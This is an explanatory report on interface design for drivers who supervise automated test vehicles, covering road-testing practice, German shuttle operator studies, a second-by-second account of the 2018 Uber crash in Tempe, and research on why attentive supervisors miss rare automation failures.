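# Designing interfaces for drivers who supervise automated vehicles under test

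## What a supervising driver does in an automated test vehicle

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate an automated vehicle and respond to traffic. Companies developing an ADS usually test it on public roads with a trained person on board who watches the system and overrides it when needed. They call this person a safety driver, test driver or safety operator; "supervising driver" covers all three. A supervising driver can protect other people only by catching the system's errors in time. In 2018, a test vehicle with a supervising driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

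The driver and the system interact through the human-machine interface (HMI). It includes the screens, sounds and vibrations that inform the driver, as well as the steering wheel, pedals and buttons the driver uses to give input.

### Why developers test on public roads

Developers do as much testing as they can in simulation and on closed tracks, since road testing is slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, whose answers explain why road testing is still necessary. Simulators poorly reproduce shadows, reflections and the quirks of real sensors. Software that worked on a developer's machine can behave differently once engineers have shrunk it to run on the car's computer. Developers also can't write test scenarios for situations they haven't thought of.

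Public roads supply those situations, and having a supervising driver makes it acceptable to encounter them there. When the driver intervenes, by taking any action that changes or ends automated control, engineers can add the scene that prompted the intervention to the tests that later software versions must pass. Song and colleagues interviewed engineers, testers and managers, most of whom the research team already knew, so their study is better evidence of why companies want road miles than of what supervising drivers do.

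The law often requires a supervising driver. In 2022, Chinese rules required human supervision of every automated vehicle under test on public roads, however advanced its design. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 supervising drivers from eight Chinese companies that year for *Work with AI and Work for AI*.

### Where supervising drivers still ride in 2026

Some companies in the United States have removed the supervising driver. *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* (Kothari, 2026) names Tesla, Waymo and Zoox as companies that offer paid rides with nobody supervising in the car. Tesla at first put its monitors in the passenger seat, and has since run some cars in Austin with no monitor inside. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions unconfirmed claims that a second car with a monitor followed them.

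Tests of new vehicles, and tests in new cities, still start with a person on board. In San Francisco and Houston, a supervisor sat in the driver's seat of each of more than 100 Lucid Gravity test cars fitted with Nuro's driving system. Kothari dates the start of this phase to January 2026, while Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026) dates it to December 2025. The companies obtained a California permit for driverless testing in May and announced the first driverless tests in November, in four cities south of San Francisco but not in Houston.

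Waymo followed the same sequence in Detroit. According to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026), the company mapped the streets, drove them for months with monitors on board, and then sent cars out with nobody at the wheel, and it follows this order in each city. In *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected*, Jacobs looked back on 2025 and reported that drivers were still overseeing Waymo's trials in Tokyo. News coverage tends to follow launches, so it probably undercounts fleets that still carry supervising drivers.

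### Why a Level 4 prototype still needs its driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 according to how person and system divide the work. Three of the levels matter here:

- **Level 2.** The car controls steering and speed, and the person watches the road the whole time. Driver assistance in privately owned cars mostly stops here.
- **Level 3.** Under certain conditions the system watches the road as well. The person may look away, but has to respond to a takeover request, a signal from the system asking the driver to take control.
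- **Level 4.** The system does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, weather and hours that its designers had in mind. If something goes wrong, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself.

On this scale a Level 4 car needs no driver, and most robotaxi prototypes are Level 4 designs. But the level describes what the designers intend the system to do, and road tests are how they find out whether it can. The Level 4 cars in the study by Chu and colleagues handled most city driving. When they ran into difficulty, they would pull over or enter some other safe state and wait for the driver to take control. However, the system sometimes failed to detect the difficulty, so the drivers had to keep judging whether the car could cope with what lay ahead and, if it couldn't, take over before the danger developed.

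A supervising driver, like the owner of a Level 2 car, has to watch the road constantly. But the owner is using a product to get somewhere, while the supervising driver is working to find faults in an unfinished vehicle whose software may have changed since yesterday. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, wants test drivers who expect failure even after long runs of success, according to its best practice for selecting and training them (AVSC, 2019). A Level 3 user is allowed to wait for a takeover request, but a supervising driver who did so would miss every error that the system fails to recognise.

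### One shift

Before the car moves, the support team confirms that new software has passed its tests, and the crew walks round the vehicle. AVSC's list of checks covers the tyres, windscreen, lights and batteries, and whether the sensors are clean, unscratched and firmly mounted. A briefing then covers what has changed since the crew's last test, what the system is known to do badly, the route, the weather and what to do after a crash. If the crew, the vehicle or the trip changes, the procedure starts again.

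One driver in the Chinese study said that engineers usually gave only a rough idea of what a new version was like and could not say when it might malfunction. Drivers then had to learn in traffic how the car now behaved. Training can reduce some of this risk. AVSC recommends practice on closed courses with injected failures, which are faults or hazards that trainers stage under safe conditions. It rules out injecting faults on public roads.

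On the route, the driver engages the ADS and checks that it has engaged. A mistaken belief about who is in control is called mode confusion. It is dangerous because the driver may fail to steer when the system is off, or steer against it when it is on.

Most of the job is monitoring. The driver has to maintain situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, for example, the driver has to see the cyclist, realise that the cyclist will swing out, and expect the car to slow down. To predict what the car will do, the driver needs to know how that particular system behaves, and one driver told Chu and colleagues that it took about a year to get to know the car. In their study, 24 of the 26 drivers said that supervising took much more attention than driving by hand, though the researchers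 point out that drivers may not want to admit to lapses.

AVSC recommends at least two people on board during early testing, so that a co-driver can follow the system's status and take notes while the supervising driver watches the road. It bans personal phones and eating, and limits conversation to the safe operation of the car. It also calls for a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate from gaze, posture or steering input whether the driver is attentive.

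The driver intervenes by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel. For 23 of the 26 Chinese drivers, any of these actions turned off the automation and gave them full control of the car. Deciding when to intervene is harder, because the company wants safety but also wants to know what the system would have done next. One driver's employer wanted drivers to be less quick to intervene, since an early takeover hides the car's abnormal reaction. Another driver's manager insisted that drivers take over promptly and not push the car's limits. These instructions had little influence in an emergency. Most of the drivers (21 of 26) preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. Differences in intervention counts between companies therefore reflect instructions and drivers' temperaments as well as the quality of the system.

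The car records each takeover, and the crew adds what the log lacks. After the trip, the crew reviews the events with engineers and documents every unplanned intervention and its outcome. Newly found limitations go into the next briefing. Reports do not always lead to changes, and one driver had reported a problem at the same intersection several times without seeing any.

Once the situation has passed, the driver re-engages the system and again has to check that it has taken over. A switch from automated to manual control is a disengagement, whether the driver or the system starts it. California's testing rules use the word only for switches prompted by a technical failure or a safety need. AVSC avoids the word because people in the industry use it for any such switch, including those for rest breaks. The broad sense is more useful for interface design because drivers need to know after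 every switch whether they or the system is in control.

### On-board operators in three German shuttle projects

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has studied the job in unusual detail, in small electric shuttles that carried passengers in and around Hamburg. *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator* (Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl, 2024) reports on interviews with nine on-board operators in October 2021, three from each of three projects, and on 32 rides that researchers had observed earlier. The manufacturers had built the shuttles for Level 4 and, in theory, to run without a person on board, but in practice the operators were busy.

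| Project | Setting and speed | Typical interventions | Manual interventions per hour | Share of events that were time-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAT | New city district, up to 25 km/h | Steering round badly parked vehicles; keeping more distance from obstacles; approving lane changes | 6.4 | 10% |
| RealLabHH | Narrow suburban streets, up to 18 km/h | Approving the way ahead at junctions and after abrupt braking; steering past close obstacles | 30.0 | 15% |
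| TaBuLa | Old town with steep, narrow streets, 18 km/h | Steering to let oncoming traffic pass, round parked vehicles and into a stop | 22.7 | 7% |

The RealLabHH operators intervened once every two minutes on average. Many of these interventions were approvals that let the shuttle continue under its own control, and few events of any kind were urgent. The HEAT operators intervened least but rated the job as the most effortful, at 79 on a scale of 0 to 150, compared with 55 in the other two projects. The settings differ too much and the numbers are too small to say why, but operators who rarely intervene may still find the work demanding.

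The operators also dealt with passengers, passers-by, the control centre, maintenance staff and, when necessary, the emergency services. AVSC, by contrast, makes the supervising driver of a test vehicle responsible only for operating it safely. HEAT came closest to that by usually sending out two operators, one to drive and one to look after the passengers.

Schrank and colleagues start from the requirements that an operator should be able to tell the state of the system at any moment and should learn why it needs help when it does. TaBuLa's operators rated their system's transparency at 4.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.3 at RealLabHH and 1.7 at HEAT. TaBuLa's main screen showed a map, recent events and errors, a picture of the sensor data with the shuttle's path, and the speed and vehicle status, and all three operators gave every part of it full marks for suitability. The two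 sensor displays at RealLabHH scored only 2.7. Those operators most valued a plain camera view of the area directly in front of the shuttle, which they could not otherwise see. TaBuLa's operators had 29 months of experience on average, compared with eight at HEAT and six at RealLabHH, so their higher ratings may reflect practice in reading the screen rather than its design. The study measured operators' opinions but not their reaction times or errors.

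Of the operators' 41 statements about workplace ergonomics, 40 were negative. The projects had fitted the operator's controls into vehicles that had no place for an operator. Operators stood for whole shifts because they could not see all the traffic from a passenger seat. One compared the constant turning between screens to a ballet performance, and another kept hitting the emergency button with an elbow. Schrank and colleagues recommend an adjustable seat, screens that face the direction of travel, and buttons placed where the operator is already looking during the task. For example, the button to approve a manoeuvre should be in the direction of the traffic that the operator must check before pressing it.

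### Announced and silent failures

Operators intervene either at the system's request or on their own initiative, and this difference greatly affects what an interface can do.

If a delivery van blocks the fixed path of one of the Hamburg shuttles, the shuttle stops behind it and the operator gets a message to steer round it. In an announced failure like this, the system detects that it cannot continue and alerts the operator. The interface must make the message clear and the handover easy. Such failures can also be urgent if the request comes late and while the vehicle is moving fast, but the operator is still told to take over.

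A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect and so gives no warning about. One of the Chinese drivers had learned from his company that the car's radar often missed low objects. If such a car approaches a piece of timber in its lane and no other sensor picks it up, the ADS plans no braking and sounds no alarm, and the display looks as it would on an empty road. The driver can notice the failure only by seeing the timber through the windscreen and realising that the car isn't slowing down. The driver who knew about the radar's weakness said that it was hard to act on this information when an obstacle suddenly appeared.

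Two rates describe how well the driver and system perform together. The failure rate is how often, per mile or hour, the system does something that would cause harm if nobody intervened. The miss rate is the share of those failures that the driver does not handle correctly and in time. The two rates are linked. AVSC warns that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer stretches as the failure rate falls, and people who watch for infrequent signals tend to detect fewer of them or respond more slowly as time passes, an effect known as the vigilance decrement.

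A driver's time budget runs from the first sign of a failure to the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent harm. It can be very short. In a made-up but realistic example, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and needs roughly 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If the car normally starts to slow 35 metres before an obstacle, a driver who waits to see whether it will do so has 21 metres, or a second and a half, to notice that it hasn't, decide to intervene and get a foot on the brake. A driver who brakes on first seeing the obstacle, 70 metres away, has four seconds, but then nobody finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself.

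## The 2018 Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising an automated Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona, for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. She was alone in the car and on her second lap of an 18-kilometre test route, and the automated driving system had been driving for 19 minutes. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Herzberg died at the scene.

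The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame. Its investigators had the automated driving system's log, video from a camera facing the driver, records of what her phone was streaming, and a recording of the driver's screen.

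### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was travelling at about the speed limit of 72 km/h (45 mph). The times in the table come from the ADS's log, except for the two moments when Vasquez moved her eyes, which investigators estimated from the video.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | ADS's label for Herzberg | ADS's prediction and response | Vasquez |
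|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 | None yet | None | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path | |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path | |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane | |
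| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path | |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | |
| About 1 | | | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | |
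| 0.02 | 63 | | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 60 | | | Brakes |

The small loss of speed before the alert had nothing to do with Herzberg. The car was slowing for a right turn.

The ADS never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed. Without that history, the ADS could not determine her direction, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. The sensors followed her for more than four seconds, but the software did not use her successive positions to predict that she would cross the car's path.

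### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. When the ADS detected one, it held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the ADS checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after the delay, the ADS braked. If it couldn't, the ADS sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

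Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the ADS recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, even without the delay, braking within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, because the braking force would have had too little time to build up. With the looser build-up limit that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at about 40 km/h.

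The ADS failed silently until 1.2 seconds before impact, giving the driver no sign of a problem. It then registered the emergency but still gave no signal for another second.

The Volvo also had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever the ADS was engaged. Uber and Volvo regarded the Volvo systems and the ADS as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems active, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to cross, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

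Volvo had an interest in that result, its simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could handle pedestrians. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, gives the result some independent support. A standard XC90 sent towards a dummy pushing a bicycle either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

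### The driver's duties and screen

Uber told its drivers to watch the road and the ADS, to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. It expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the ADS had made an error or misclassified an object. Under an instruction like this, part of the time budget for avoiding a collision passes before the driver is supposed to act.

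Taking over was easy. Braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console ended automated control immediately.

Drivers also had to report unusual events on a tablet mounted in the middle of the dashboard, which showed the route and the car's progress. While the car was moving, they could tag an event, such as a stopped school bus, a strange reaction by the ADS or an equipment fault, with one or two touches. After a driver disengaged the ADS, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that the driver could mark whether the situation had been hazardous. Drivers occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

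Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet logged no alert or touch at that time. Her phone had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road, and she had placed it at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the section of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

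Earlier in the trip, while the show was also streaming, the system alerted her that the ADS was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, tagged the event, and re-engaged the ADS after ten seconds. This was a single event, but it suggests that an alert could bring her attention back to driving.

### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. A second operator sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's planned path and noting events. When the tablet made this work easier, Uber merged the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Vasquez had started training as the second operator and began working alone on 25 October 2017.

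The NTSB pointed out that a second person would also have kept watch and reminded the driver to do the same. With that person gone, Uber depended on its rules and on a camera facing the driver. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but managers rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing, so the rate of phone use is unknown.

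Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no reprimands and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber encouraged drivers to report one another, but a driver working alone has no colleague in the car to notice phone use.

### How long an attentive driver would have had

When the ADS first detected Herzberg, the car was 107 metres away and still in a bend, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lanes. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision, as she entered the lane next to it. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or within 3.5 seconds of the ADS first detecting her. It concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four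 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

These figures are probably too low. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so it can start braking later than this subtraction implies. A calculation based on distances gives about 2.6 seconds from the end of the bend and 4.2 seconds from first detection, assuming full braking starts at once.

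Herzberg was also visible. Four nights later, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 194 metres. That officer knew what to look for, so the test is better evidence of the lighting and the line of sight than of how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

### Findings, changes and prosecution

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to watch reliable automation less closely. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while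 impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The evidence that complacency affected Vasquez herself is circumstantial. She started the show before the drive, so she did not gradually lose concentration while trying to watch the road. After seventy-three uneventful trips, she may have believed that she could watch a show during a drive without consequences, but the investigation did not establish when the habit began.

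Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h. It made changes to both the car and the driver's job:

- **Software.** The ADS could now predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's history when the label changed. Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. In its own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.
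- **Volvo's safety systems.** Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. The collision warning and emergency braking then stayed on in automated mode.
- **Crew and hours.** Two people rode in the car again, and the one in the passenger seat did the tagging. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It had previously allowed ten hours of driving.
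- **Monitoring.** A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but it had tested the change only at 40 km/h, well below the speed of the Tempe car. It also created a separate safety department. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

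Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A year later they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which KTNV reported carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The Independent reported that Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the felony could become a misdemeanor.

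*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article on the case, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It classes the car as Level 3, which would allow the driver to look away until the car signaled the driver to take over. The NTSB describes the car as intended to be Level 4, and in any case Uber's rules required the driver to watch constantly. An attentive driver would not have had to react instantly.

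### One driver's failure, or the test's

Several facts support the reading that one person failed to do her job. Vasquez's training included dummies moving into the road, and she knew that phones were forbidden. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. She had time to stop, and no alarm or tablet task drew her eyes from the road.

But this reading assumes the driver was an exception, which is hard to believe when even a barely functioning checking process found 18 other phone violations. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers but used software that made no allowance for them, and it relied on a driver it rarely checked to handle emergencies. It had also disabled a second braking system and removed the second person from the car. Streetsblog reported that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the drivers' task would be.

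Vasquez's conduct explains why she missed Herzberg, but not why a single driver's miss was enough to kill someone. The second reading, that Uber relied on its drivers' attention but did little to ensure it, is a much better supported explanation for that. Nobody measured how well Uber's other drivers watched the road, so the investigation can't establish it, and Uber could not have known how often its drivers missed hazards.

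### What a different interface could have changed

An alarm for looking away from the road would have had the best chance of helping. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact. An alarm set to three seconds would have sounded with three seconds left, which is enough time to look up and brake. One set to five seconds would have sounded only as she was already looking up. The three-second alarm would also have gone off many times earlier in the trip, and a supervisor might have stepped in days or weeks before the crash. It would have missed 16 of her 23 looks down in the last three minutes, because they lasted less than three seconds.

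Volvo's collision warning might have prevented the crash even without its automatic braking. If the warning had sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, as in the simulation, the operator would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up and brake fully in time to stop. In the actual crash, she took about a second to turn the wheel after looking up, so it would have been close. Even if she had braked slightly too late to stop, slowing the car might have given Herzberg time to get across.

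An alert at the start of action suppression would have come too late, because the car needed about 21 metres to stop from that speed and had about 22, which left the driver practically no time to react. Uber could have programmed the ADS to warn drivers about objects whose labels kept changing. Such a warning could have come earlier, since Herzberg's label was already switching 3.8 seconds before impact. Drivers might not have tolerated these warnings if labels often switched harmlessly, and the NTSB report gives no figure for how often that happened.

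Better override controls would have made no difference, because turning the wheel already disengaged the ADS immediately. A screen showing what the ADS had detected would not have helped a driver who was looking at her phone. For most of the last six seconds, the screen would have shown a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object outside the car's path, while a woman walking into that path was visible through the windscreen.

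## Why attentive people miss rare failures

In Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez did not notice a pedestrian because she was looking at her phone. An employer can ban phones and check video of the driver, but experiments show that people who watch the road also miss hazards, or see them and act too late. Psychologists have found several reasons. People detect less the longer they watch, check a system less carefully once it has proved reliable, and overlook things that seldom appear. Sometimes they see a hazard in time to act but expect the car to deal with it.

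All of these causes can affect the same driver on the same shift, but an interface designer needs to tell them apart. For example, an alarm that sounds when the driver looks away can't help a driver who is already looking at the hazard.

### Detection falls as the drive goes on

Psychologists first studied the vigilance decrement with simpler tasks than driving. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether it also affects people who monitor an automated car. Participants sat in a simulator for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards while the car drove itself. Although they knew that hazards would come, they detected fewer of them and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) puts the drop in detection at 30% between the beginning and the end of the drive.

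These drivers rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, and they struggled to stay engaged, so having too little to do probably doesn't explain why their attention drifted. The Hamburg shuttle operators who intervened least also rated their work as the most effortful. If sustained watching is tiring in itself, drivers don't get to rest during a quiet shift.

In a second simulator study by the same researchers, drivers' ability to react to hazards that the automation couldn't detect fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). DeLucia told Rice University (2019) that the difficulty of monitoring over time seems to extend to automated cars.

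These percentages are not estimates of how often a supervising driver would miss a silent failure. The researchers had to show hazards far more often than a mature test vehicle makes dangerous errors to measure a change in detection within 40 minutes. Their sessions were also short. Even after the Tempe crash, Uber let its drivers supervise for two hours before a break, three times as long as a session.

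### Reliable automation gets less scrutiny

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, matched the rarity of real failures more closely by having the automation fail only once. Their flight simulation had three tasks: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. One group did all three tasks at once, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task instead.

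The people with three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's one failure than at noticing an engine malfunction under manual control. Their other work was the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from leaving the engines to the automation. Molloy and Parasuraman also found that more of these people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. The group with the simple vigilance task showed the same decline, but the people who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods.

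An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh shows more directly that reliability is part of the cause. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

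If people neglect reliable automation mainly when other work competes for their attention, a company can help supervising drivers by removing that work, for example by having a co-driver take the notes. However, Greenlee and colleagues also gave participants only a monitoring task, and detection still fell. Having a single task probably protects drivers less than it protected the people watching engine gauges, because gauges stay in one place and have a known normal state, whereas a hazard on the road can come from many directions and look like almost anything.

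The interface can also draw drivers' attention away from the road. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 ordinary drivers in a simulator of a Level 3 car. They gave the drivers no films or games, to see where people look when driving is all they have to attend to. The drivers consistently looked at the road when driving manually, but when the car drove itself, they looked for long stretches at a tablet showing the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car perceived its surroundings.

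These drivers could rely on the system to tell them when to take over, so looking at the tablet was reasonable. A supervising driver who looked at a status screen for that long would miss silent failures. Cai and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze at the road when they drove by hand and 41% when the car drove itself.

### Rare things are harder to find

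Rarity causes people to miss things even when they aren't tired and have no automation to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The participants knew what they were looking for and could take as long as they liked over each picture. They still missed targets, partly because they stopped looking too soon. Someone who has found nothing in picture after picture learns to answer "nothing there" quickly, and this answer is nearly always right. People also become less willing to report a doubtful object as a target when targets are rare.

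A break should help with the vigilance decrement, which develops over time, but the events the driver is watching for are just as rare afterward. A driver who has checked the gaps between parked vans a thousand times without seeing anyone step out may give the next gap only a brief glance. As the system becomes safer, the driver's suspicions of it turn out to be wrong more often.

Unlike a series of still pictures, a road has hazards that move and grow, and drivers don't have to declare each stretch safe before going on to the next. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave participants visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a hazardous or non-hazardous road scene. Participants pressed a hand-held button as soon as they detected a hazard. The time they had spent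 looking away didn't affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how fast they responded. Glaser and colleagues suggest that an imminent hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically.

If this is right, rarity should matter most for hazards that are still developing or are off to one side. But the participants had to look out for hazards and only had to press a button. That is easier than deciding, after the car has driven well for weeks, that it won't stop this time.

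### Seeing the object and waiting for the car

Ordinary drivers faced that decision in an experiment on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues published the results in 2018 as *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later timed each step of the drivers' reactions from videos of the experiment. Several members of both teams worked for Volvo.

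Seventy-six people each supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat was actually driving it, so the researchers could give everyone the same smooth ride. They told participants to supervise continuously and to intervene whenever necessary, by steering or braking. They also explained what the system could not handle, with examples such as objects in the lane. Sixteen participants got this information in writing, and the other 60 had detailed classroom training.

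At the end of the half-hour, the test car came through a bend and over a crest, and a stationary object appeared in its lane 206 metres ahead. The object was a garbage bag for 46 participants and an inflatable car for the other 30. The lead car soon blocked the view for about five seconds, then suddenly changed lanes when the test car was about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

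Three seconds was enough time to avoid the object. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs roughly 27 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver who braked fully within about 1.7 seconds of the lead car's move could have stopped in time. The driver could have steered round the object even later.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the full two seconds before they reached it. The analysis counted any look through the windscreen in the direction of travel as eyes on the road, so it can't prove that every driver looked directly at the object, but the object was straight in front of them. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. All 55 who avoided the object had started to steer at least a second before they reached it.

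#### Hands on the wheel

Thirty of the participants had to keep their hands on the wheel. If a driver let go for more than five seconds, a message appeared on the instrument display, and after ten seconds a sound came with it. Shortly before the object came into view, 28 of the 30 had their hands on the wheel, but the rule did not reduce the number of crashes.

| Drivers who crashed | Inflatable car | Garbage bag | Both objects |
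|---|---|---|---|
| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Not required to | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| All drivers | 8 of 30 (27%) | 13 of 46 (28%) | 21 of 76 (28%) |

Among the 60 drivers who had classroom training, those with the rule started to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for those without it. Pipkorn and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. The groups were so small that the rule could still have had a moderate effect in either direction, but there is no sign that it solved the problem.

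They caution that the result applies to a stationary object ahead. If the car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver who is already holding the wheel may counter it by reflex. They also cite a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which cars silently drifted out of their lane. Drivers intervened more successfully when they were required to hold the wheel after ignoring reminders to pay attention.

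#### Reminders to look at the road

Every participant got attention reminders after long or repeated looks away. A test leader in the back seat watched the driver on video, timed these looks and triggered a message such as "Stay attentive! Look ahead". If the driver ignored it, stronger reminders followed, with a sound or a red icon.

All 76 drivers were subject to the reminders, so these results can't show how many more would have crashed without them. The reminders may well have kept some people's eyes on the road. But a reminder to look ahead contains no information about whether the car will brake, and 21 drivers crashed while looking ahead.

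In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten, Victor and colleagues reviewed the full drives of 54 of the participants and found three habits linked to crashing. Some drivers spent little time looking at the road ahead, some kept their gaze unusually fixed on its centre, and some were slow to respond to reminders. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of those who crashed had the first habit. So although the drivers who crashed were looking at the road just before they crashed, most had paid it little attention during the previous half-hour, despite the reminders.

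#### What the drivers expected

After the drive, the researchers asked participants how much they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Forty-six reported high trust, 26 reported low trust, and four were in the middle. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% later said in interviews or questionnaires that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not.

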